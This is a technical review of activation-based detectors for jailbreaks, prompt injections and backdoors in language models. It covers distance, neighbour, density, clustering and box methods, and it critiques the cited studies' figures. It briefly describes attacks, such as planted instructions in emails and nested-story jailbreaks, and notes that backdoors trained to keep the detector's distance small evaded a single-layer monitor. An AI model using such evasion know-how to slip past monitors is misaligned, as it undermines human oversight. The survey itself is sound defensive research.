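In every model, the detector flagged fewer plain harmful requests than jailbreaks of any kind. This is expected, because the distance responds more to unusual form than to content. A detector trained on labelled attacks showed that information about content was available, separating plain harmful requests from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.98 or more in all four models, compared with 0.65 to 0.94 for the distance. However, it needed 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt, while the distance adds less than 0.1% to the computation of a single run.

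The detector did better on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger in the prompt. It reduced the average success rate of triggered prompts from nearly 100% to between 0.7% and 9.4%. It also caught every prompt in which an email or a piece of code contained a planted instruction to do a different task. It detected 100% of malicious code planted in emails, but between 43% and 100% when the surrounding text was about code and the planted lines looked less out of place.

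False alarms are the main obstacle to using this method. The threshold was meant to flag 10% of clean prompts, which is already a lot, but it flagged 12% to 22% on average across the models and tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of clean examples. Those examples must also come from the intended use, because a threshold based on general instructions did not transfer to emails or questions about code.

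An attacker who controls training can evade the detector too. When Min and colleagues trained three types of backdoor to keep the distance small, one type succeeded 76.5% of the time under the strongest pressure, and the other two succeeded 16.5% and 4% of the time. A single-layer detector missed at least 90% of triggered prompts for all three types.

### Following the distance through a reply

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that the activations of many jailbreak prompts overlap with those of benign prompts at first, then drift towards the harmful class as the model writes its answer. They therefore recompute the distances at every token.

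One method fits a benign and a malicious Gaussian at each of eight layers, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. To keep the covariances manageable, it reduces the activations to the 64 directions with the most variance and adds a constant to every variance. At each token of the reply, the score is the distance to the benign mean minus the distance to the malicious mean. The method smooths this score over eight tokens, averages it over the eight layers and blends it with the score so far. If the result stays above the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign replies for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks whether the text is unsafe.

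Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. The defence cut the average success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. It intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested stories.

These figures are for the distances and the judge together. Without the judge, the distances raised the false-positive rate on Vicuna 7B by 18.4 percentage points, although the threshold was meant to flag at most 0.5% of benign replies. With the judge, the increase was 1 point. The false-positive test included XSTest's safe questions that sound alarming, on which the system called the judge an average of 0.47 times per question, compared with 0.06 for Alpaca's everyday instructions. A threshold set at a quantile of benign scores therefore guarantees little about the false-positive rate when the benign inputs change, even with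 thousands of examples to fit on.

The distances save time. The full system added 190 milliseconds per reply, compared with 750 when the judge was called every 40 tokens without the distances, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Liu and colleagues do not report how many attacks the judge alone would have stopped, so we don't know how much the Gaussian models contribute to the detection rate.

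## Nearest neighbours and kernel density estimates

A Gaussian model gives each class a single oval, whatever shape its examples form. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods assume no overall shape. They keep every labelled activation and classify a new one by the stored examples closest to it, so the boundary can follow a curve or surround several separate groups. The result depends on how the auditor measures closeness, and closeness is much harder to measure in thousands of dimensions than in two.

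### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new activation to its k-th closest stored example. If the auditor stores only harmless examples, a large distance means the input is unlike them. Sun and colleagues introduced this score for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for each stored example and uses a quantile of the results as the threshold.

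These methods need actual points, so suppose the auditor has five examples from each class of the running example:

- harmless: (−3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (3, 0) and (5, 0)
- harmful: (3, 3), (4, 2), (4, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 3)

With k = 2, the largest distance from a harmless example to its second-nearest harmless neighbour is 5.1. With this as the threshold, P = (6, 0) passes at 3.0 and R = (0, −8) fails at 8.5. But all five harmful examples also pass, because each is within 4.1 of its second-nearest harmless neighbour. The threshold is too loose to exclude them because the gaps between the five harmless examples are as wide as the gap between the classes.

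### Comparing the distances to both classes

With harmful examples as well, the auditor can subtract one distance from the other:

score = distance to the k-th harmless example − distance to the k-th harmful example.

A positive score means that the harmful examples are closer. For P, the result depends on k.

| k | Harmless distance | Harmful distance | Score of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.83 | −1.83 (passes) |
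| 2 | 3.00 | 3.16 | −0.16 (passes) |
| 3 | 6.08 | 3.61 | +2.48 (flagged) |

P has two harmless examples nearby, but the third nearest is in the middle of the wide harmless oval. The harmful examples are close together, so the third nearest to P is hardly farther away than the first. A small k makes the boundary follow individual examples, including any with wrong labels. Increasing k smooths the boundary, but uses examples farther away and can favour the more compact class.

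Some detectors instead use the share of harmful examples among the k nearest neighbours of either class. One of P's three nearest neighbours is harmful, as are three of its five nearest, so the majority vote also changes from harmless to harmful when k goes from 3 to 5.

Straight-line distance ignores the wide horizontal spread of harmless inputs, which is the same problem that LDA corrected. Whitening the points with the pooled variances of 5 and 1 makes P pass at every k from 1 to 5, though the margin at k = 5 is only 0.07.

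### How a distance implies a density

Draw the smallest ball around an activation h that reaches its k-th neighbour among n stored examples. The ball contains a share k/n of the examples, and dividing that share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density:

p(h) ≈ k / (n · V · rᵈ),

where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking inputs by neighbour distance is therefore the same as ranking them by estimated density. Dividing the harmful estimate by the harmless one and taking the log gives

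log-likelihood ratio ≈ d · log(r₀ / r₁) + log(n₀ / n₁),

with 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. If the classes have equal numbers of examples, this ratio has the same sign as the difference in distances. If they don't, the plain difference favours the larger class, whose examples are closer together simply because there are more of them.

A kernel density estimate fixes the size of the neighbourhood instead of the number of neighbours in it. It places a small Gaussian bump of width w on each stored example hᵢ and averages the bumps:

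p(h) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (2πw²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2w²).

Here ‖h − hᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two activations. Feinman and colleagues used such estimates in 2017 to detect manipulated images from the last hidden layer of a classifier. The width w, also known as the bandwidth, plays the part of k. In the example, it changes the log-likelihood ratio as follows:

| Width | P | R |
|---|---|---|
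| 1 | −3.1 (passes) | −33.5 (passes) |
| 2 | −0.2 (passes) | −8.3 (passes) |
| 3 | +0.3 (flagged) | −3.6 (passes) |

P's classification changes at a width of about 2.2. As the width grows further, every stored example counts almost equally, and the score comes to depend only on the average squared distance from P to the examples in each class.

With a width of 1, the kernel estimate makes the harmless class e^33.5, or about 350 trillion, times as dense at R as the harmful class, although the nearest example of either class is 7 units away. Both densities come from the far tails of the bumps, so the ratio mostly reflects the shape of the bump. The neighbour estimate with k = 1 makes the harmless class only 2.4 times as dense there. As with Gaussian models, a separate check for unfamiliar inputs avoids relying on such ratios. The distance to the nearest stored example can serve as that check.

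### Length and angle

Many detectors compare the directions of activations instead of their positions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. If x and y both have length 1, then

‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cosine similarity),

so after rescaling to length 1, straight-line distance and cosine similarity select the same neighbours. The resulting boundary consists of rays from the origin, and moving an activation along its ray never changes the verdict.

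Rescaling helps if length varies for reasons unrelated to harm, as Müller and Hein found for Mahalanobis distance on images, but it can also hide how unusual an activation is. In the running example, R points in the same direction as the harmless example (0, −1), so rescaling puts both at the same point and R's distance to its nearest neighbour falls from 7 to 0. The choice of origin also matters, because subtracting a mean from all the activations changes the angles between them.

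### Why thousands of dimensions are a problem

In a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the distance between two random points averages about 90.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The nearest of 1,000 stored examples is typically only about 3% closer than the average one, an effect called distance concentration. By the neighbour formula, even a 1% shorter distance implies a density about 8 × 10¹⁷ times as high.

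The bandwidth is hard to choose for the same reason. At a width of 1, the nearest example in this cloud contributes about e^250 times as much as an average one, so the kernel estimate reduces to the distance to the nearest neighbour. At a width of 64, it contributes only 6% more, and the estimate reduces to the distance from the class mean. A width in between may suit one part of the space but be too narrow where examples are sparse and too wide where they are crowded.

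In high dimensions, more data hardly improves a kernel density estimate. For a smooth density and the best possible kernel width, the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples in two dimensions, 16 times as many in 12, and more than 10³⁰⁸ times as many in 4,096.

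Real activations are less evenly spread than a round cloud, so the distances between them vary more. But if a few directions contain most of the variance, they largely determine which examples are neighbours, whether or not those directions are related to harm.

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before looking for neighbours. Schwarz's local method, which did well on matched pairs, first whitened the activations in at most 150 dimensions. Another remedy is to replace each activation with a few numbers that describe its neighbourhood, and estimate the density of those numbers.

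### Trust the Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its detector, T3, learns only from prompts presumed safe and flags whatever looks atypical. Three separate embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and T3 rescales these vectors to length 1. Because T3 doesn't use the activations of the model it protects, its results are evidence about neighbour methods in general, not about harmful regions in a chat model's activation space.

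For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest reference prompt. It draws a similar ball around every test prompt, reaching to the k-th nearest *test* prompt. It then computes four statistics for each test prompt:

- precision: whether the prompt lies inside at least one reference ball
- density: the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts
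- recall: the share of reference prompts inside its own ball
- coverage: whether its own ball contains any reference prompt at all

A safe prompt should lie inside k reference balls on average, while an isolated prompt may lie in none. T3 uses three embedding models to compute 12 numbers per prompt. It then fits a density model to the numbers for safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine sums weighted Gaussians centred on some of the stored examples, so it closely resembles a kernel density estimate in 12 dimensions.

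The main experiments used about 40,000 prompts from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly as the safe set. The appendix also lists hh-rlhf, a dataset whose "safe" replies include lists of profanities, according to the paper. The claim that T3 learned only from safe text is therefore doubtful.

The error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones, although the paper describes them as the false-positive rate when it catches 95% of harmful ones. The 22.17% reported for one test matches 133 of its 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of its 1,500 safe prompts. In another test, 4.35% matches 2 of 46 attacks. The table below uses this reading and gives results for the support vector version and for plain neighbour distance on text embeddings.

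| Harmful test set | AUROC, plain neighbour distance | AUROC, T3 | Harmful prompts missed by T3 at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.803 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.772 | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| CivilComments | 0.800 | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.425 | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.672 | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.560 | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.379 | 0.759 | 68.0% |
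| BeaverTails | 0.221 | 0.608 | 87.6% |

The first three sets contain offensive posts and comments, and the rest mostly contain harmful requests. T3 does best on the posts, but the safe prompts in every row come from the general collection of instructions, so the detector may partly be separating social-media posts from instructions. Testing it on inoffensive posts would show how much this affects the results.

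The plain neighbour distance scores below 0.5 on AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and BeaverTails. Harmful requests in these sets tend to lie closer to the stored safe prompts than other safe prompts do, which contradicts the assumption that harmful requests are unusual.

T3 seems to do better largely because of recall and coverage, which depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Without those two statistics, its miss rate on four benchmarks rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. Ganguly and colleagues' own derivation suggests why. The expected recall of a prompt is approximately

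(k/n) · p(prompt | safe) / p(prompt | test batch),

where n is the number of test prompts. If the whole batch is harmful, as their analysis assumes, this is a likelihood ratio between safe and harmful prompts. The batch then supplies information about the harmful class, although T3 never trained on it. Prompts within an attack benchmark also tend to resemble one another, which makes the balls around them small. In live traffic, most of a harmful request's neighbours in the batch could be ordinary requests, and the two statistics would probably be much less useful. Ganguly and colleagues do not test batches in which harmful prompts are rare.

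The OR-Bench test of T3 compares safe and toxic prompts from the same benchmark. After fitting on 3,500 of the benchmark's alarming but safe prompts, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25% of the toxic prompts at a 5% false alarm rate. On hh-rlhf, where preferred and rejected replies can differ by a single word, T3 did no better than guessing.

They also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids based on the covariance of each point's neighbours. The ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and performance fell almost to chance. With a small k, there are too few neighbours to estimate the covariance required for local whitening.

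### A vote among labelled neighbours

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, do use a model's own activations, and they store both classes. Their detector covers text and images, and looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model processes. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activation at the last token in each of a range of layers, and optionally reduce it to between 64 and 512 dimensions.
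2. At each layer, find the k stored examples with the highest cosine similarity, with k between 3 and 11.
3. Compute the share of those neighbours that are malicious.
4. Average the shares over the layers, and flag the input if the average reaches a threshold.

The stored set has about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. Azov and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the settings that missed the fewest attacks with at most 0.1% false alarms. The table shows the results on unfamiliar text.

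| Detector | Model | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means (EEG-Defender) | Vicuna 7B | 82% | 62% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (PIShield) | Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Difference in neighbour distances (RCS) | Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| Neighbour vote (SALLIE) | Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| Difference in neighbour distances (RCS) | Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 31% | 4% |
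| Neighbour vote (SALLIE) | Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 25% | 6% |

The table does not show that neighbours beat class means or logistic regression, because those two detectors used other models. Azov and colleagues also fitted the logistic regression and set its threshold on the same validation data. A classifier usually separates the examples it was fitted on better than new ones, which could explain why the logistic regression flagged every benign text in the test.

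Only the two neighbour methods use the same activations and data. RCS, the Representational Contrastive Scoring method of Hua and colleagues, first trains a projection to separate the classes, then subtracts the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 40th-nearest benign one. On Phi-3.5, RCS catches more attacks than the vote but raises far more false alarms, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the scores and where the thresholds were set. Its results also depend on the random start of training. On Gemma text, its F1 was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs and 0.32 in a third. The vote, which involves no random training, had an F1 of 0.85.

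Reducing the dimensions also makes the search faster and requires less storage. For images in Gemma, comparing full activations took about a second per input and required 10.4 gigabytes. With 64 dimensions, the search took less than 50 milliseconds, required about 0.3 gigabytes and was nearly as accurate on validation data.

### Ranks instead of distances

Distances at different layers have different scales, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use ranks instead. At each layer, they sort 800 benign and 800 malicious stored prompts together by distance from the new prompt, then average the ranks of the 10 nearest benign ones. A prompt surrounded by benign examples gets a low average. Each prompt has a sequence of these averages, one per layer, and an outlier detector fitted only to benign prompts flags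 unusual sequences.

The average AUROC over ten kinds of jailbreak ranged from 0.92 to 0.95 across four models. Accuracy improved as k rose to 10 and changed little beyond that. Straight-line distance worked best, though cosine distance also did well. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector flagged only 2% of the alarming but benign prompts from OR-Bench. But 200 of the stored benign prompts also came from OR-Bench, so this result does not show how often the detector would flag such prompts from a new source.

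Ranking discards the distances. In the running example, all five harmless examples are closer to R than any harmful one, so R gets the lowest possible ranks and looks perfectly harmless. An auditor who wants to detect novelty would also need to keep the distances.

### Refused and accepted requests

Neighbour distances can also be used to compare a model's refusals of harmful requests with its compliant replies. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, added optimised suffixes to 800 harmful prompts and gave them to Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens of each reply and measured the mean distance to the five nearest stored examples of each outcome. The score was the mean distance to refusals minus the mean distance to compliant replies.

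The AUROC on the test data was 0.960. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the detector correctly flagged 13 of 14 accepted requests and wrongly flagged 27 of 226 refused ones, so about two thirds of its flags were wrong. With only 14 accepted requests, all these figures are uncertain.

The stored examples were also unbalanced, with 526 refusals and 33 acceptances. Accepted test replies were on average slightly closer to the stored refusals (2.91) than to the stored acceptances (2.98), while refused replies were 1.33 from the stored refusals. The score could still rank the two groups well because ranking depends on how scores differ between the groups, not on whether each reply's score has the correct sign.

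Xu's boundary separates compliance from refusal, not harmful requests from harmless ones. The optimised suffixes made replies more likely to begin with a word such as "Sure", and the activations come from those opening words. A classifier that uses only the text of the first eight tokens might do as well, but Xu did not test one.

None of these studies fits a plain kernel density estimate to the activations of harmful prompts. The closest is T3's support vector machine, which works on neighbourhood statistics from separate embedding models.

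## Clusters, boxes and mixtures drawn around harmful examples

Nearest-neighbour methods store every example, whereas clustering summarises the examples as a few groups, which makes a harmful region easier to store and inspect. But a clustering algorithm only assigns examples to groups, without setting where each group ends. The auditor must add that boundary, for example a radius around each group's centre, a box around its members or a cut-off on its density.

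### k-means and the number of groups

The simplest algorithm, k-means, sorts examples into k groups, where the auditor chooses k:

1. Pick k starting centres, usually at random.
2. Assign each example to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

K-means lowers the total squared distance between the examples and their centres. The result depends on the starting centres, so researchers run the algorithm many times and keep the run with the lowest total. *Characterising mortality dynamics across countries and time using a multi-stage clustering approach* (2026) used 1,000 random starts. K-means uses only the distance to the centre, so it works best when the groups are round and similar in size, and it tends to cut a long oval into pieces.

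A variant, spherical k-means, rescales every vector to length 1 and so groups vectors by angle. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used it to sort training examples into 512 clusters by which of a model's internal features they activated. The paper first set aside the shortest 5% of vectors, because the direction of a vector close to zero is unstable.

The ten examples from the previous section show how k-means can go wrong. With k = 2, the best split puts the harmless examples (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one group and the other seven in another. If the horizontal axis measures how sensitive a topic is, k-means has separated ordinary topics from sensitive ones and grouped two legitimate requests with all the harmful ones. This split has a total squared distance of 26.9, compared with 44 for the split by harm. With k = 3, the harmful examples get their own group.

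The total can't be used directly to choose k, because it keeps falling as k grows. The elbow method looks for the point after which it falls much more slowly. The silhouette instead compares two distances for each example:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the groups are well separated, a value near 0 that they overlap, and a negative value that the example may be in the wrong group. In the running example, the average silhouette is 0.56 for two groups and 0.49 for three, so it favours the split by topic.

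The elbow and silhouette methods can also disagree. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered benchmark prompts by their text embeddings. The elbow method gave five groups, while the silhouette method gave six, with a score of 0.455. The paper concludes that the prompts naturally form six categories of harm. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a moderate score, and the silhouette method cannot select a single group.

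### Where a group ends

The five harmful examples in the running example are centred at (4, 3). The smallest circle around that centre that contains them all has a radius of 1, and the tightest upright box runs from 3 to 5 horizontally and from 2 to 4 vertically. Both pass P and R, but they end exactly where the five examples do, so the circle catches only 39% of new harmful points and the box only 47%.

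A box can also cover too much space. If a second harmful group lay around (−4, 3), a single box around both groups would include the empty space between them. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) therefore clusters the points first and draws a box around each cluster, but leaves open which clustering algorithm is best.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used this combination to detect unfamiliar images. For each class that an image classifier knew, they ran k-means on the activations, adding clusters until the total squared distance to the cluster centres no longer fell by more than a set fraction. They then rejected any image whose activation lay outside all the boxes for its predicted class. Balls worked less well than boxes because a ball has the same radius in every dimension, while neurons differ in their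 range.

Henzinger and colleagues reduced false alarms by enlarging the boxes. On handwritten digits, with five known classes and five unknown ones, enlarging them by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. They also warn that an activation inside a box may not belong to the class the box describes. Their two networks had 40 and 84 neurons in the last hidden layer, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a language model's activations.

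### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for crowded areas separated by sparser ones. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and the groups can have any shape. It works as follows:

1. Find each example's core distance, which *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) defines as the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. It is short in crowded areas and long in sparse ones.
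2. For every pair of examples, take the largest of three numbers: the two core distances and the distance between the examples. This is the mutual reachability distance, and it moves isolated examples away from all the others.
3. Connect the examples with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins them all with the smallest total length.
4. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller groups.
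5. At each break, accept a part as a new group only if it reaches a minimum cluster size. As *Fast conformational clustering of extensive molecular dynamics simulation data* (2023) explains, the examples in a smaller part count as noise.
6. Keep the groups that persist over the widest range of densities.

With m = 2, the links among the five harmful examples are 1.4 long. The links that attach (3, 0) and (5, 0) are 2.2 long, and those that attach the other three harmless examples are 3.2 long. Cutting every link longer than 2 leaves the harmful examples as one group and all the harmless ones as noise. This works only because the harmful examples happen to be closer together than the harmless ones.

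When the auditor clusters only harmful examples, the points HDBSCAN labels as noise are known harmful examples that fall outside every region. A high minimum cluster size can therefore leave whole kinds of harm uncovered. HDBSCAN also relies on sparse gaps between clusters, which are harder to find in thousands of dimensions because distances between points are all similar there.

### Gaussian mixtures

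A Gaussian mixture describes the examples as a weighted sum of K Gaussian clouds:

p(h) = π₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K),

where N is the Gaussian density, each component has its own mean μ and covariance Σ, and the weights π add up to 1. The usual fitting procedure resembles k-means, but it divides each example among the components in proportion to how well each explains it. It then recomputes the weights, means and covariances from these shares, and repeats. If all the components are round and equally narrow, the shares become all-or-nothing and the procedure turns into k-means.

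The auditor can choose K, the number of components, by comparing the density that different mixtures assign to held-out examples or by using the Bayesian information criterion. This criterion penalises a mixture for each of its parameters. A full covariance matrix adds millions of parameters to each component, so auditors often use diagonal matrices instead.

Like a single Gaussian, a mixture needs a density cut-off, such as the 5th percentile of its density at the examples it was fitted to. That cut-off should keep about 95% of new examples of the same kind if the mixture hasn't overfitted.

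### Boxes and mixtures around toxic text

Kezins and colleagues compared single boxes, HDBSCAN boxes and mixtures on three toxicity classifiers. They trained the classifiers starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the activation just before each classifier's final weighted sum. The examples came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. They built each region from 9,900 toxic examples and tested it on 100 other toxic examples and 100 benign ones.

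To make the boxes fit tightly, they rotated the activations so that the axes matched the principal directions of the toxic examples. The box ran from the lowest to the highest value on each axis. For the HDBSCAN version, they clustered the examples by cosine distance and gave each cluster its own rotated box. The table shows the share of toxic test examples inside the region (recall) and the share of benign ones outside it (usually called specificity, though they call it precision).

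| Region | Classifier | Toxic examples inside | Benign examples outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | GPT-2 | 83% | 56% |
| HDBSCAN boxes | GPT-2 | about 61% | about 65% |
| Single box | Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 89% |
| HDBSCAN boxes | Llama 3.1 8B | at most 28% | about 64% |

For BERT, the HDBSCAN boxes excluded nearly all benign examples but contained fewer toxic ones than the single box did. For GPT-2, clustering excluded somewhat more benign examples than the single box, but also many more toxic ones. For Llama, clustering did not help. If the two figures in the last row are for the same cluster size, the boxes contained 36% of benign examples but only 28% of toxic ones.

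Small clusters cause a further problem in Llama's activation space. A cluster of 500 examples spans at most 499 dimensions, so its box has zero width in the remaining 3,597, and practically every new activation falls outside it. Dropping those dimensions solves this, but the box then includes any activation that differs from the cluster only in the dropped dimensions. The minimum cluster size for Llama was 25, which allowed such small clusters, and it is unclear how the study handled them.

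The mixtures used a cut at the 5th percentile of density. With diagonal covariances, recall for Llama reached 97%, close to the 95% the cut is designed to produce. A region covering the whole space would have 100% recall, so this figure means little without knowing what share of benign examples the region excluded. Kezins and colleagues give that share only in a chart, and state that diagonal covariances favoured recall and full covariances favoured precision. For BERT, mixtures with full covariances excluded nearly all benign examples, but their recall fell as the number of components grew.

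### What a certificate proves

Kezins and colleagues drew these regions to check whether a classifier flags every point inside them. As in logistic regression, the probability rises with the weighted sum w · h + b, so the lowest sum in the box also gives the lowest probability. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, that lowest sum is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

A linear classifier's lowest score in a box occurs at the corner that takes the lower end of each range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. If the classifier flags this corner, it flags the entire box. Rotating the weights along with the activations keeps the result exact.

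In the running example, the LDA rule has weights of 0.8 and 3 and a cut-off of 6.1. The worst corner of the tight harmful box is (3, 2), which scores 8.4, so the box passes. A box large enough to hold 95% of the harmful class has its worst corner at about (1.8, 0.8), which scores 3.7. That box fails because the test depends entirely on a corner where harmful points are rare, even though LDA flags 98% of harmful points.

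The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose 10,000 examples form a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. A typical example lies 64 units from the centre, but a corner of the box around all the examples lies about 250 units away.

Every box in the study failed, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds tested. The single boxes were certain to fail because, in their final form, they enclosed all 10,000 toxic examples, some of which scored below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the lower of the two thresholds was 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80 respectively. These low-scoring examples are real misses that can be found just by running the classifiers on the toxic examples.

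Passing the test would prove that the classifier flags every activation in the box. New toxic text can still fall outside the box, as 77% of it did for Llama. In GPT-2, 44% of benign test examples fell inside the single box, so a classifier that passed the test on that box would wrongly flag that 44%. The proof also covers only the final weighted sum, not how the model turns text into activations. A failing point can't be turned back into a prompt, so nobody can check whether any text produces it.

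For mixtures, the calculation gives a probability. A weighted sum of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian, so the share of component c that the classifier flags is

1 − Φ((t − w · μ_c − b) / √(wᵀΣ_c w)),

where t is the threshold converted to the scale of the weighted sum and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the components by weight gives the certified share. The table compares it with the classifiers' measured results on 100 toxic and 100 benign examples. The main threshold balances the two error rates, and the lower one is the lowest score of any toxic test example.

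| Classifier | Certified share, main threshold | Toxic examples flagged, main threshold | Certified share, lower threshold | Benign examples flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |

Llama's two thresholds are the same. The certified shares differ from the measured ones by 5 to 31 points. Part of the difference may arise because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 200 examples. But the certified share also describes the fitted mixture rather than the toxic text. BERT's mixture has one component, so its certificate amounts to fitting a bell curve to the classifier's scores. Counting how many of the 10,000 toxic examples score above the threshold would give the share without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores.

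### Does the larger model spread harm more widely?

Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's 23% recall to toxic activations spread over a vast area. A box's recall can't show this, because the box grows with the data. If all of Llama's activations were ten times as far apart, the box would be ten times as wide and its recall would be the same.

The number of dimensions is a simpler explanation. The following estimate is not from the study. Suppose the 9,900 fitting examples and one new example come from the same source. In any given dimension, each of the 9,901 examples is equally likely to have the highest value and equally likely to have the lowest, so the new example falls outside the range of the others with a probability of 2/9,901, or about 0.02%. A box contains the new example only if it falls within that range in every dimension.

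| | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected recall if dimensions are independent | 86% | 44% |
| Lowest possible expected recall, however they are related | 84% | 17% |
| Measured by Kezins and colleagues | 83% (GPT-2) | 23% (Llama) |

The second row adds up the chances of falling outside the box in each dimension, which can only overstate the total chance. Both estimates assume axes fixed in advance, but Kezins and colleagues fitted the axes to the same examples as the box, which lowers recall further. Suppose 9,900 examples come from a round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Along one of the fitted axes, the variance of those examples is only about 0.13, while new examples still have a variance of 1. So many axes have this kind of gap that almost no new example would fall inside the box. Real activations are not round, so this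 doesn't predict Llama's recall, but it shows that low recall need not mean that harmful examples are unusually spread out.

Much of the gap between GPT-2 and Llama may therefore come from dimension alone. Kezins and colleagues list high dimension as a limitation of boxes. To test this explanation, one could reduce Llama's activations to 768 dimensions, refit the box and see whether recall rises to GPT-2's level.

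Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same effect with the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points. They took features of ImageNet photographs from a trained image classifier and randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 dimensions. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They argue that this share is a poor indicator of how well a classifier works on new data. Llama fits that view, with the highest classifier AUROC of the three (0.994) and the lowest box recall.

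For independent Gaussian dimensions with fixed axes, making the box 10% larger in every direction would raise the expected recall at 4,096 dimensions from 44% to a little over 80%. The auditor would need to check how many more benign examples fall inside the larger box.

### One tight cluster or several?

The opposite claim is that harmful prompts form one tight cluster while safe prompts scatter. An informal experiment on Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, seemed to show this. At the layer where the two kinds of prompt were furthest apart, the variance was 0.27 for harmful prompts and 0.62 for safe ones.

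A lower variance doesn't show that there is only one cluster, because several small groups close together also have a low variance. The lower variance may also reflect the choice of prompts, since Kaur found that those in attack benchmarks tend to resemble one another. The experiment also averaged activations over all the tokens of each prompt, and averages over more tokens usually vary less, so a difference in prompt length alone could make one class look tighter. Pythia is a base model without safety training, so a tight group in its activations would not be evidence of a learned refusal region.

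Better-controlled evidence suggests that categories of harm share a component but also differ from one another. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, matched in topic and sentence form, for each of 11 categories of harm. For each category, they computed the mean difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts, then removed the part along a general harm direction computed from all categories together, leaving the part specific to that category.

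They added these leftovers to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In Qwen2.5 7B, the leftover for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points, while the leftover for illegal activity raised it by 5.1. The order of the categories was similar in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So the leftovers for some categories contain information about harm that the general direction lacks, while others mostly contain information about the category's subject matter. *HarmThoughts* (2026) similarly reports that different kinds of harmful reasoning, such as producing harmful content and concealing it, correspond to distinct directions in four models.

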